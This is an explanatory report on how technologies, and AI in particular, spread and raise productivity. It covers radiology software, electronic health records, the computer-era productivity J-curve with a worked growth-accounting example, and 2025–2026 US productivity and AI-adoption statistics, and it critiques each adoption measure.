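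Radiology software is also narrow. A typical product looks for one thing, such as bleeding in the brain, in one type of scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover what a radiologist checks at a glance. Products can fail on unfamiliar images too. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American sources. On new X-rays from the same sources, it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93 per cent of the time. On X-rays from a third hospital, it did so 82 per cent of the time. The model had partly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common at one of them. A department that buys such a product has to test it on its own patients first, and regulators usually require only evidence that a new device is about as good as one already on the market.

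Liability also limits the use of AI in radiology. In the United States, the radiologist who signs a report is responsible for mistakes in it, whether or not software helped to write it, so a careful radiologist reads the scan anyway and saves little time. If software read scans alone, an injured patient might sue the hospital, the doctor or the manufacturer, and courts have decided few such cases. Mousa found malpractice policies that exclude any diagnosis made by software without a doctor's review. Federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms.

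Payment rules can slow or speed the spread of a product. American insurers usually pay a fee for each scan that a radiologist interprets, and nothing more if the hospital has bought software to help. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms was an exception. The Food and Drug Administration first approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay extra for its use in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85 per cent of the cancers with the software and 87 per cent without it, so the payment had spread a product that did not improve detection.

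Removing both of these obstacles may not be enough to bring a technology into wide use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software that tests for eye damage from diabetes without a specialist. The manufacturer accepted liability for the software's errors, and Medicare later set a fee. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 insurance claims for the test by mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes.

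Recent software for mammograms is much better than older versions. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to decide which mammograms needed two radiologists, the standard there, and which needed only one. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found slightly more cancers. American clinics normally use one radiologist per mammogram, so they have no second reading to drop. To save as much work, they would have to let software read some scans alone, which federal rules forbid.

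Radiology is only partly a case of a good technology going unused, because some of the products were not good enough to use. Better data and more testing could fix that over time, but liability and the rules for mammograms will change only if legislators, courts and insurers change them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in all work where errors are dangerous, for similar reasons.

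### When adoption was quick

Competition doesn't always speed up adoption, though economists often suggest it as the remedy when adoption is slow. Football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, export nearly everything they make and have been losing a lot of market share. Pakistan's share of US imports of footballs fell from 71 per cent in 1996 to 17 per cent in 2012, while China's rose from 19 to 71 per cent, according to the 2014 draft of the study by Atkin and colleagues. Most owners still passed up a saving worth about a tenth of their profits. Competition can even discourage investment. Feigenbaum and Gross cite evidence that cement plants with more rivals nearby were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns, probably because each plant sold too little to recover the cost.

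In 2008 only about 9 per cent of American hospitals had even a basic system of electronic health records, although such systems had existed for decades. Doctors disliked changing how they worked, and much of the benefit went to insurers and patients instead of the hospital that paid for the system. A 2009 law offered hospitals large payments from 2011 for using electronic records, and cut Medicare income from 2015 for those that didn't. Adoption then rose much faster, and by 2015 about 84 per cent had a basic system.

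Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) tested whether hospitals would have done this anyway by comparing those eligible for the payments with types the law left out, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. In eligible hospitals, adoption grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the law and 14.2 points a year after it. In the excluded hospitals, growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points a year. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an effect of about 8 points a year.

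The law paid hospitals to install electronic records and use them in specified ways, but it could not make them redesign their work. Christine Sinsky and colleagues (2016) watched 57 American doctors at work and found that they spent 27 per cent of the day with patients and 49 per cent on electronic records and desk work. Their study has no figures from before the law, so it can't show how much of that work the new systems caused.

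## Investment that comes before the output: computers and the productivity J-curve

Companies in most industries bought computers long before hospitals did, but for years the national figures showed little benefit. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that you "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox. American output per hour had grown by nearly 3 per cent a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War, but by only about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973, even as firms filled their offices with computers.

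*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth* describes three explanations that economists have offered. Statisticians may have missed some of the extra output, people may have expected too much of computers, or firms may have needed time and unrecorded investment to learn how to use them. A new general-purpose technology could easily produce all three effects at once.

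Another, simpler reason was that firms did not yet have many computers. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and other office machines supplied at most 1.5 per cent of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8 per cent by 1990. As with early steam engines, even very fast growth in something so small could add little to the total.

### The surge of 1995 to 2004

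From about 1995 American output per hour grew by roughly 3 per cent a year, twice as fast as before, but growth slowed again after 2004. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) report in *The Productivity J-Curve* that total factor productivity grew by 1.63 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 0.40 per cent a year from 2005 to 2017. They calculate that the American economy would have been about 17 per cent larger at the end of 2017 if the faster rate had lasted.

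Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2000), economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration in productivity growth in the late 1990s. Some of this came from the computer industry, which was building much faster machines with the same inputs, and some from the firms that bought them. Retailing was one of the industries where productivity growth sped up. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found that nearly all of retailing's productivity growth in the 1990s came from new shops that replaced less productive ones, much as new cotton mills had replaced bad ones in France.

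If computers had stopped improving in 1995, the computer industry's own gains would have ended, but retailers could still have opened shops designed around the barcode scanners and stock-control systems already on sale.

### Firms that changed the work as well

Some firms gained far more from computers than others. To find out why, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2002) studied about 300 large American firms. They combined data on each firm's computers from 1987 to 1994 with a survey of how it organised work, including whether staff worked in teams and how much they could decide for themselves. Computers added more to output in firms that gave teams and individual workers more responsibility. These firms also employed better-educated staff.

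Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) then used data on 527 large firms to measure how long the gains took. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as ordinary equipment of the same cost would be expected to add. Over five to seven years, they added up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms had also been investing in new ways of working, which took years to finish and did not appear in the accounts.

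Neither study proves that reorganisation caused the gains. A well-run firm might buy more computers, give its staff more freedom and be more productive for some other reason. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012) found better evidence by looking at British workplaces that changed owners. Workplaces taken over by American multinationals began to get more out of their computers, but similar workplaces taken over by other foreign multinationals did not. They traced most of the American advantage to the way managers hired, promoted and rewarded people.

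### The growth accounting

Statisticians don't count a firm's new procedures as output when the firm develops them, or as capital once it uses them. The J-curve model describes how these two omissions affect measured TFP.

The standard calculation, which the first section introduced with typical numbers, is:

measured TFP growth = gY − a × gK − b × gN

Here gY, gK and gN are the growth rates of output, capital and hours, and a and b are the shares of income that go to capital and labour.

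Now suppose that firms also produce a kind of capital that nobody records, such as procedures and trained staff. Call the value they produce in a year U, the stock they have built up H, and the income that this stock earns in a year R. Total output is then Y + U. It can grow because firms use more recorded inputs, because they use more hidden capital, or because TFP really improves. Leaving out some small terms, this gives:

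gY + (U/Y) × gU = a × gK + b × gN + (R/Y) × gH + true TFP growth

Moving the recorded inputs to the left turns that side into measured TFP growth plus the hidden output, so:

measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − (U/Y) × gU + (R/Y) × gH

The U term is the missing output, and the R term is the missing input. While firms are building hidden capital, U grows quickly but the stock is still small and earns little, so the missing output outweighs the missing input and measured TFP growth is too low. Later, U levels off or falls while firms use the stock they have built. Measured growth is then too high, because the hidden capital produces recorded output but is not counted as an input. If hidden investment, hidden capital and ordinary capital all end up growing at the same rate, the corrections and the small terms left out here cancel, and measured growth is right again.

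### Two years in one firm

The firm in the first section's example lost 5 per cent of its $500,000 output while its staff worked out new procedures. Suppose the procedures are worth the $25,000 of output the firm gave up. In the second year everyone returns to ordinary work, and the procedures add $27,500 to output, which repays their cost with a 10 per cent return. The procedures are obsolete after that year. The firm's equipment stays the same throughout.

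| | Before | Year 1: building | Year 2: using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Recorded output | $500,000 | $475,000 | $527,500 |
| Procedures produced (unrecorded) | $0 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Output the procedures add | $0 | $0 | $27,500 |
| Measured TFP growth | | −5% | +11% |
| True TFP growth | | 0% | 0% |

In year 1 the missing output is $25,000, or 5 per cent of the previous year's $500,000, so measured growth is 5 percentage points too low. In year 2 hidden investment falls by $25,000, or 5.3 per cent of year 1's measured output of $475,000, and the hidden capital starts to earn $27,500, or 5.8 per cent. Together these make measured growth about 11 percentage points too high.

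The firm paid for the procedures, just as it would have paid for a machine, so true TFP does not change. If it made new procedures every year, it would sell $502,500 every year, and the official growth rate of zero would be correct.

### Putting a value on hidden capital

Applying the model to a whole economy requires an estimate of U, which by definition nobody records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from stock market values. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets cost, part of the excess may be the value of its procedures and skills.

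"The Productivity J-Curve" first estimates hidden capital related to research and development, using data on listed American companies from 1961 to 2017. Each dollar of research capital went with roughly two to three dollars of market value, which suggests a good deal of hidden capital. Yet counting it hardly changed total factor productivity (TFP) growth, because companies had been increasing their research spending steadily for decades.

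They had no comparable company data for software and computer hardware, so they relied on an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. It found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. For their main estimates they assumed $10. On that assumption, software alone put the true level of TFP 18 per cent above the official one at the start of 2017, and software spending was still rising fast enough to hold down measured growth. Hardware spending had slowed, which caused the official figures to overstate TFP growth by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016.

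The size of the correction depends on these choices. The 2018 draft, which included research, put true TFP 22 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017. The published article (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson 2021), which counted hardware and software, put it 15.9 per cent above.

They also asked whether AI could already be hiding growth. American GDP grew 0.55 points a year more slowly in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, a difference worth $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies were spending an estimated $26 billion to $39 billion a year on AI, so each dollar would have needed to bring $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment to account for the gap. That is plausible next to the $12 for computers. But in the equation, only growth in hidden investment lowers measured growth. A steady $107 billion a year would lower it only in the first year. To lower growth by 0.55 points every year, hidden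 investment would have to rise by about $107 billion every year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought that AI had only just become large enough to matter.

### AI in American factories

The best direct evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from manufacturers. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, conducted with the Census Bureau, of manufacturers' use of AI in 2017 and 2021. About 23 per cent of plants used some form of AI in 2021. The systems did jobs such as inspecting products, planning maintenance and forecasting sales. Large language models were not yet in common use.

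Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity (TFP). McElheran and colleagues also estimated the effect for plants that would adopt AI only if they had the necessary skills on site, and found a loss of about 44 per cent. They warn against treating this as typical. The same method implies that plants without AI had 40 per cent higher labour productivity if other plants in their company used it. Both effects are large enough to suggest that the method exaggerates.

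Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods in stock, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants lost the most productivity, and about half of their loss came from giving up management routines that had worked well for them, such as those used in lean manufacturing.

Early adopters later grew faster than other manufacturers. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. But these results cover only survivors, so if some manufacturers failed because of a costly AI project, the average overstates the payoff. McElheran and colleagues also don't know the year each plant started using AI, and their data end in 2022. They called their evidence causal in the abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, but dropped that word from the December 2025 abstract.

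This J-curve differs from the model's, in which a firm's lost output turns into a useful asset that statisticians overlook. McElheran and colleagues think much of the loss in factories was real, because disruption and abandoned routines don't leave an asset behind.

### Was the payoff from computers real?

Robert Gordon, an economic historian, accepts that computers raised productivity but thinks they did so only once. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that firms had largely finished replacing typewriters, paper files and card catalogues by about 2004. He estimates that TFP grew by 1.03 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, little more than half its rate between 1920 and 1970.

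The J-curve does not explain why the surge ended. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted hidden capital in their 2018 draft, TFP growth fell from 2.53 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.85 per cent in 2005–17. This slowdown is bigger than the one in the official figures, because hidden investment had also grown quickly in the 1990s. Productivity growth also slowed outside America. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, slides for a talk, Syverson (2022) showed that it slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries.

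But we would expect any technology with a limited number of uses to produce only a temporary surge in growth. If computers could raise output by 15 per cent in total and firms took ten years to get there, growth would be about 1.4 points a year faster for ten years and then return to normal, but output would stay 15 per cent higher. Gordon's point is therefore an argument against permanently faster growth, but not against a large gain.

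In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) compared American manufacturing industries that invested heavily in information technology with those that invested less, leaving out the industries that make computers. On some measures, productivity grew somewhat faster in the heavy investors, but only until the late 1990s. Where productivity rose, it was because employment fell even faster than output. This is hard to reconcile with the J-curve, because firms that had built valuable hidden capital should have been able to sell more, or at least to keep pace with other industries.

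This is good evidence that many manufacturers got little from computers, but the study leaves out wholesalers and retailers, which accounted for much of the surge outside computer-making. Output in an industry can also fall because of foreign competition, even if its firms use their computers well.

### An excuse for any disappointing figure

In the worked example, measured TFP would have fallen by the same 5 per cent in year 1 if the new procedures had turned out to be useless. An optimist can therefore attribute weak figures to hidden investment and strong ones to its payoff. David and Wright gave a similar warning about their own comparison with electric power. They wrote that the history of the dynamo can show that it is too early to give up on a technology, but not that the gains will come.

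Hidden investment needs to be estimated independently of the productivity figures, but stock prices are a weak basis for doing so. Investors may value a company highly because it has few competitors or because they are too optimistic about its prospects, and the method would count the extra value as hidden capital in both cases. During a bubble in AI shares, it would greatly overestimate hidden capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also assumed that each dollar of computer spending brought the same amount of hidden investment every year, and they acknowledge that a rising amount would change their results for the productivity slowdown.

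Simple arithmetic rules out the largest claims about how much growth hidden investment hides. To lower measured growth by one percentage point a year in a $30 trillion economy, hidden investment would have to rise by about $300 billion every year. After five years, firms would be spending $1.5 trillion a year more on it than at the start, enough to employ 10 million full-time workers at $150,000 each. That much work would almost certainly show up in a survey of how employees spend their time. Hidden investment that lowered measured growth by a tenth of a point would be much harder to detect, but it would also explain much less of any shortfall in growth.

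### American productivity to late 2026

American productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it. On 5 November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published preliminary figures for the third quarter, covering businesses other than farms. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, the growth we would see if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Quarterly rates jump around a great deal, so longer periods are a better guide:

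| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Start of 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The 2.7 per cent comes from Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* and predates some revisions. The others are official figures, and the last appears in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The extra 0.7 points a year since 2019 have added up to nearly 5 per cent more output per hour.

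When productivity jumped in the third quarter of 2025, economists cited by ColoradoBiz said that investment in AI was raising output while hiring slowed. But investment in AI can raise output per hour even if nobody works better with it. Most economists surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expect AI to raise American labour productivity moderately or substantially, but their forecast doesn't measure AI's effect so far.

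The timing of productivity growth is only limited evidence that AI raised it. The average since 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT existed. Growth picked up at the start of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firm could have reorganised around it. Firms had hired heavily in 2022, which pushed output per hour down, and Indeed Hiring Lab describes the growth since then as a recovery from that slump. Growth measured from a low point looks high whatever the cause. Growth over the latest year was 2.1 per cent, no faster than the average since 2019, although far more people were using AI by then.

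The official figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing its estimates of output, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. It later raised its estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. Revisions this large can hide a modest effect from AI or create the appearance of one.

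A rough calculation shows how much AI could have added to productivity growth by 2025. Workers used generative AI in 5.7 per cent of working hours in August 2025, according to the St Louis Fed figure in the first section. If it made each of those hours 20 per cent more productive, output per hour would be about 1.1 per cent higher. Spread over the time since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.4 points a year, or a third of the difference between annual productivity growth in 2023–25 (2.7 per cent) and in 2007–19 (1.5 per cent). If AI made each hour only 5 per cent more productive, it would explain about a twelfth of the difference.

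## How much of today's AI is being used

The estimate of how much AI could have added to American productivity relied on a single figure, the 5.7 per cent of working hours in which workers used generative AI in August 2025. More people and firms use it now. It is much harder to say how much of its capability they leave unused, because the answer depends on what counts as use.

### People

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). More than 100 million were paying users, including business accounts, so roughly eleven in twelve pay nothing. These are OpenAI's own figures. The company had already reported 1.2 billion weekly users for late September, up from 1 billion in August, according to The Free Press Journal's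 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, so the December figure shows little about growth in the autumn.

Surveys can measure AI use without relying on companies' own counts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives quarterly estimates of the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose. That share rose from 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2.5 points a quarter.

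Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) reported that 39.4 per cent of working-age Americans had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Only 20 per cent had used the internet after two years, or personal computers after three.

Generative AI's adoption looks faster than the personal computer's partly because of the choice of starting dates. The three-year figure for the personal computer counts from 1981, when IBM's model went on sale, although the adoption lags in the second section date its invention to 1973. Counted from the transformer paper of 2017, generative AI took seven years to reach 39 per cent. Generative AI was also cheaper to try, since anyone with a phone could open ChatGPT for free, while a personal computer in the early 1980s cost well over a thousand dollars. It spread fast partly because people had already bought the phones, computers and internet connections they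 needed to use it.

### Firms

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks employers whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share that had at 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025, 21.8 per cent in late July 2026 and 24.6 per cent in early October.

Earlier figures aren't comparable with later ones, because until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which leaves out a firm that uses a chatbot for its accounts. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) charted the answers by firm size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 per cent said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30 per cent said yes to the new one by February 2026. The change in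 wording probably explains most of the increase.

The survey's wording changed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence". In the first survey with the new name, the share of firms that did not know whether they used AI rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, and the share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has shown that the new name caused the change. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent. In the next survey, 25.0 per cent of all firms answered yes.

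These figures count every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025. These firms were larger than average, and employed 32 per cent of workers. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that an even larger share of workers, about 41 per cent, said they used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Some of them probably work for firms whose managers don't know about it, or don't count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the firm.

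Other surveys give far higher figures for firms:

- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 per cent of the firms used AI.
- In a survey of small businesses by Goldman Sachs, 86 per cent used it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All the owners had completed the bank's own training programme.
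- Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey, found that 89 per cent of respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, as IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes.

The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to AI use at the typical American firm, because it is nationally representative and its question covers only the last two weeks. The other surveys mostly describe large firms or firms that were already interested in AI.

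### A curve through two points

If every American firm eventually uses AI, the logistic formula from the second section and two of these readings imply that half will be using it around the end of 2028. The logarithm of users divided by non-users rose from −1.56 in mid-November 2025 to −1.12 in early October 2026, an increase of 0.44 in 46 weeks, or 0.50 a year. It reaches zero when half of all firms use AI, which at that rate takes another 1.12 / 0.50, or about 2.2 years.

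Small changes to the inputs move that date a long way:

| First reading | Second reading | Assumed ceiling | Half of all firms use AI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3%, mid-November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 | 100% | End of 2028 |
| 17.3%, mid-November 2025 | 21.8%, late July 2026 | 100% | August 2029 |
| 18.9%, late January 2026 | 24.6%, early October 2026 | 100% | January 2029 |
| 17.5%, early February 2026 | 24.6%, early October 2026 | 100% | June 2028 |
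| 17.3%, mid-November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 | 60% | End of 2029 |
| 17.3%, mid-November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 | 45% | Never |

Rounding also affects the forecast. Starting the July calculation from 18 and 22 per cent instead of 17.3 and 21.8 lengthens the wait from about three years to three and a half. The third and fourth rows start only two weeks apart, and use of AI surely did not fall by 1.4 points in that time. The difference between them is therefore mostly survey noise, and it shifts the forecast by seven months.

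The ceiling is the bigger problem because, as with the factory motors, early data can't reveal it. AI use could level off far below 100 per cent, as hybrid corn did in some places, if AI isn't profitable for firms such as small builders. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, expects about 45 per cent of firms in its member states to use AI by the end of the decade unless governments do more to help, according to *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The curve in the first row would put American firms above 60 per cent at the start of 2030.

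Firms' plans are a useful guide to AI use in the near future. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reported by TechInformed, compared these plans with what firms did six months later. In 2023 firms expected their AI use to grow much faster than it did, but in late 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent did. The plans cover only six months, so we can't use them to estimate how high AI use could eventually go.

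At a logistic growth rate of 0.50 a year, AI use would spread from 10 to 90 per cent of firms in about nine years. Electric motors took thirty years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the power used in American factories. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one small motor hardly changed the share of factory power, while a firm can count as an AI user if a single employee uses a chatbot.

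### Hours and dollars

Most people who use generative AI use it lightly. Nearly 90 per cent of American users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Since 62 per cent of working-age adults use it, about 15 per cent of working-age adults are daily users. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, but they average only 1.5 hours a week, under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

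Spending is even more uneven. Ramp, which handles other firms' expenses, can see what its customers pay for AI. Its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 56.8 per cent of them paid for AI in October. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, less than a $20 ChatGPT subscription. The top 1 per cent spent a median of $10,200 per employee, over 600 times as much, and accounted for 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earned from Ramp's customers.

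Some of that difference probably comes from companies paying for their customers' use of AI as well as their own. Ramp describes the top 1 per cent as mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies, and many such companies build products on top of language models. Ramp's customers aren't typical either, since the share using AI is more than twice that in the Census survey.

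Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Firms still buy very little AI for other departments.

### OpenAI's measure

OpenAI's report *Ending the Capability Overhang* tries to measure depth of use directly. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and the newer ones write out intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI counts the tokens in that working, called reasoning tokens, as a measure of how much work the model does for a user. Among people who pay for the same Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user.

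The heavy user gets almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. So the sevenfold gap comes partly from asking harder questions, or asking the model to think longer, and partly from sending a little over twice as many messages. OpenAI's own employees average 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user, and the company takes this as a sign that the true overhang is more than sevenfold.

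The ratio between the 95th percentile and the median Plus user can't measure unused capability, as OpenAI wants it to. If everyone on the Plus plan doubled their use, people would be using far more of what the models can do, but the 95th percentile would still be seven times the median, so the measured overhang would not change. If only the heavy users cut back, the measured overhang would shrink even though people were using less of what the models can do. In most activities, some people also do far more than the median person because they need to. A programmer may use ChatGPT much more than a florist does, even if both use it as much as is useful to them.

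Token counts are also a poor measure of value. A user who asks for the longest reasoning on a question about train times uses more tokens than one who finds a costly mistake in a contract with one short query. The count depends on the model too. If OpenAI released a version that reached the same answers with half as many tokens, everyone's measured use would halve. Growth in use can look very different when measured by spending instead of tokens. Ramp's customers spent 1.65 per cent more on AI in October than in September, while the average price of a token fell by 21 per cent. If all the money went on tokens, they bought about 29 per cent more of them.

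Differences in who subscribes also weaken the comparison between countries. People in leading countries use three times as many reasoning tokens per user as those in lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages. But $20 a month is a lot of money in Pakistan, so subscribers there are likely to be unusually keen users. OpenAI acknowledges this in a note on its method, and adds that the data exclude its most expensive plan and the software companies that use its models directly, which would make the gap look too small.

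OpenAI argues that deeper use of AI brings greater benefits, citing a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used advanced features reported saving more time. The survey doesn't show that the features caused the savings, since people whose work suits AI would both use more features and save more time. OpenAI also warns in the report that many customers have not tried its better tools. Among monthly users of its Enterprise plan, 19 per cent had never tried data analysis and 14 per cent had never tried reasoning, though more than four-fifths had tried each.

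OpenAI's commercial interest was plain at the launch, when Osborne announced the report together with new programmes in education, health and other fields that the company offers to governments. The bigger weakness, which OpenAI concedes, is that comparing users doesn't measure the limit of what the models can do.

Even very heavy users of AI run into a limit, possibly their own attention, that has little to do with skill. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied their own employer, where staff have strong reasons to use AI and plenty of help with it. By August 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken non-technical employees half their working week. Many employees now spend time building tools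 to keep track of the agents. If attention is the limit there, other firms can't close the whole gap between what AI can do and how it is used by training people to use it more.

### Tasks that AI could do and tasks it does

Anthropic has compared actual use of AI with an estimate of what is possible, which is closer to the definition of a capability overhang. Its researchers started from a government database that lists the tasks in about 800 American occupations. They estimated what is possible using ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that speedup would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured actual use by looking at which tasks people give to Claude at work. A task counts as covered once it appears often enough, with full weight if Claude does it automatically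 and half weight if a person works through it with Claude's help.

An invented job shows how the two scores work:

| Task | Share of working time | Possible | Actual use of Claude | Adds to "possible" | Adds to "covered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data | 40% | 1 | Automatic | 40 | 40 |
| Writing reports | 30% | 1 | With a person | 30 | 15 |
| Checking records | 20% | 0.5 | None | 10 | 0 |
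| Visiting clients | 10% | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 80 | 55 |

Only 10 points of the 25-point gap come from a task that nobody does with Claude. The other 15 come from giving reports half weight, even though every report in this job might already involve Claude.

For occupations in computing and mathematics, the researchers found that AI could do 94 per cent of tasks and covered 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 per cent. Thirty per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage. In *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* McCrory (2026), who heads economics at Anthropic, writes that there is no job in which AI systematically handles every task.

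The 61-point gap in computing is the best-known figure for unused capability, but it could be wrong in either direction. Several things make it too large. The figure counts only use of Claude, so a task that people do only with ChatGPT counts as unused. The half weight also widens the gap, as do overly generous ratings of what a language model could speed up. One task rated this way is authorising drug refills, which the researchers never saw Claude do. The law may bar pharmacists from handing that task over, in which case the gap reflects a legal limit rather than unused capability.

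Other factors make the gap look smaller than it is. The ratings describe the models of early 2023, and today's models can do much more. A task also counts as covered once enough people somewhere bring it to Claude, even if most workers in the occupation never do, so the 33 per cent doesn't mean that AI does a third of the work in computing. The researchers list model limitations among the reasons for the gap, along with legal constraints, missing software and the need for people to check the results.

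### Profits

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 44 per cent of respondents whose organisations use AI said they were scaling it across the whole enterprise, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. The share of large firms scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent, while the share of smaller firms stayed at 22 per cent. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Tinkoff and colleagues class about 6 per cent as high performers, meaning that they attribute at least 5 per cent of their operating profit to AI and call its effect significant.

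Eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. McKinsey attributes the difference to most firms adding AI to existing work, while high performers redesign the work around it. This matches what happened when factories adopted electricity. But McKinsey earns money by advising firms on such redesigns, and well-run firms may be better both at redesigning work and at getting results from AI.

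Some of the gains also don't show up in profits. If every insurer cuts the cost of handling claims by 5 per cent, competition may push premiums down by about the amount saved, so customers benefit but no insurer reports a higher profit. Employees may keep the time they save. AI also costs money, and about a fifth of respondents said this was limiting their use.

### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Gap | What it counts as unused |
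|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | About three-quarters of firms | Firms that report no use in the last two weeks |
| Working hours | About 94 per cent of hours in August 2025 | Every hour without generative AI, including work it can't help with |
| OpenAI's reasoning tokens | Seven to one | Whatever the median user would have to add to match a heavy one |
| Anthropic's task coverage, computing jobs | 94 against 33 per cent | Possible tasks that people rarely bring to Claude, and half of each task they share with it |
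| McKinsey survey | 63 per cent of respondents | Any use that managers can't connect to profit |

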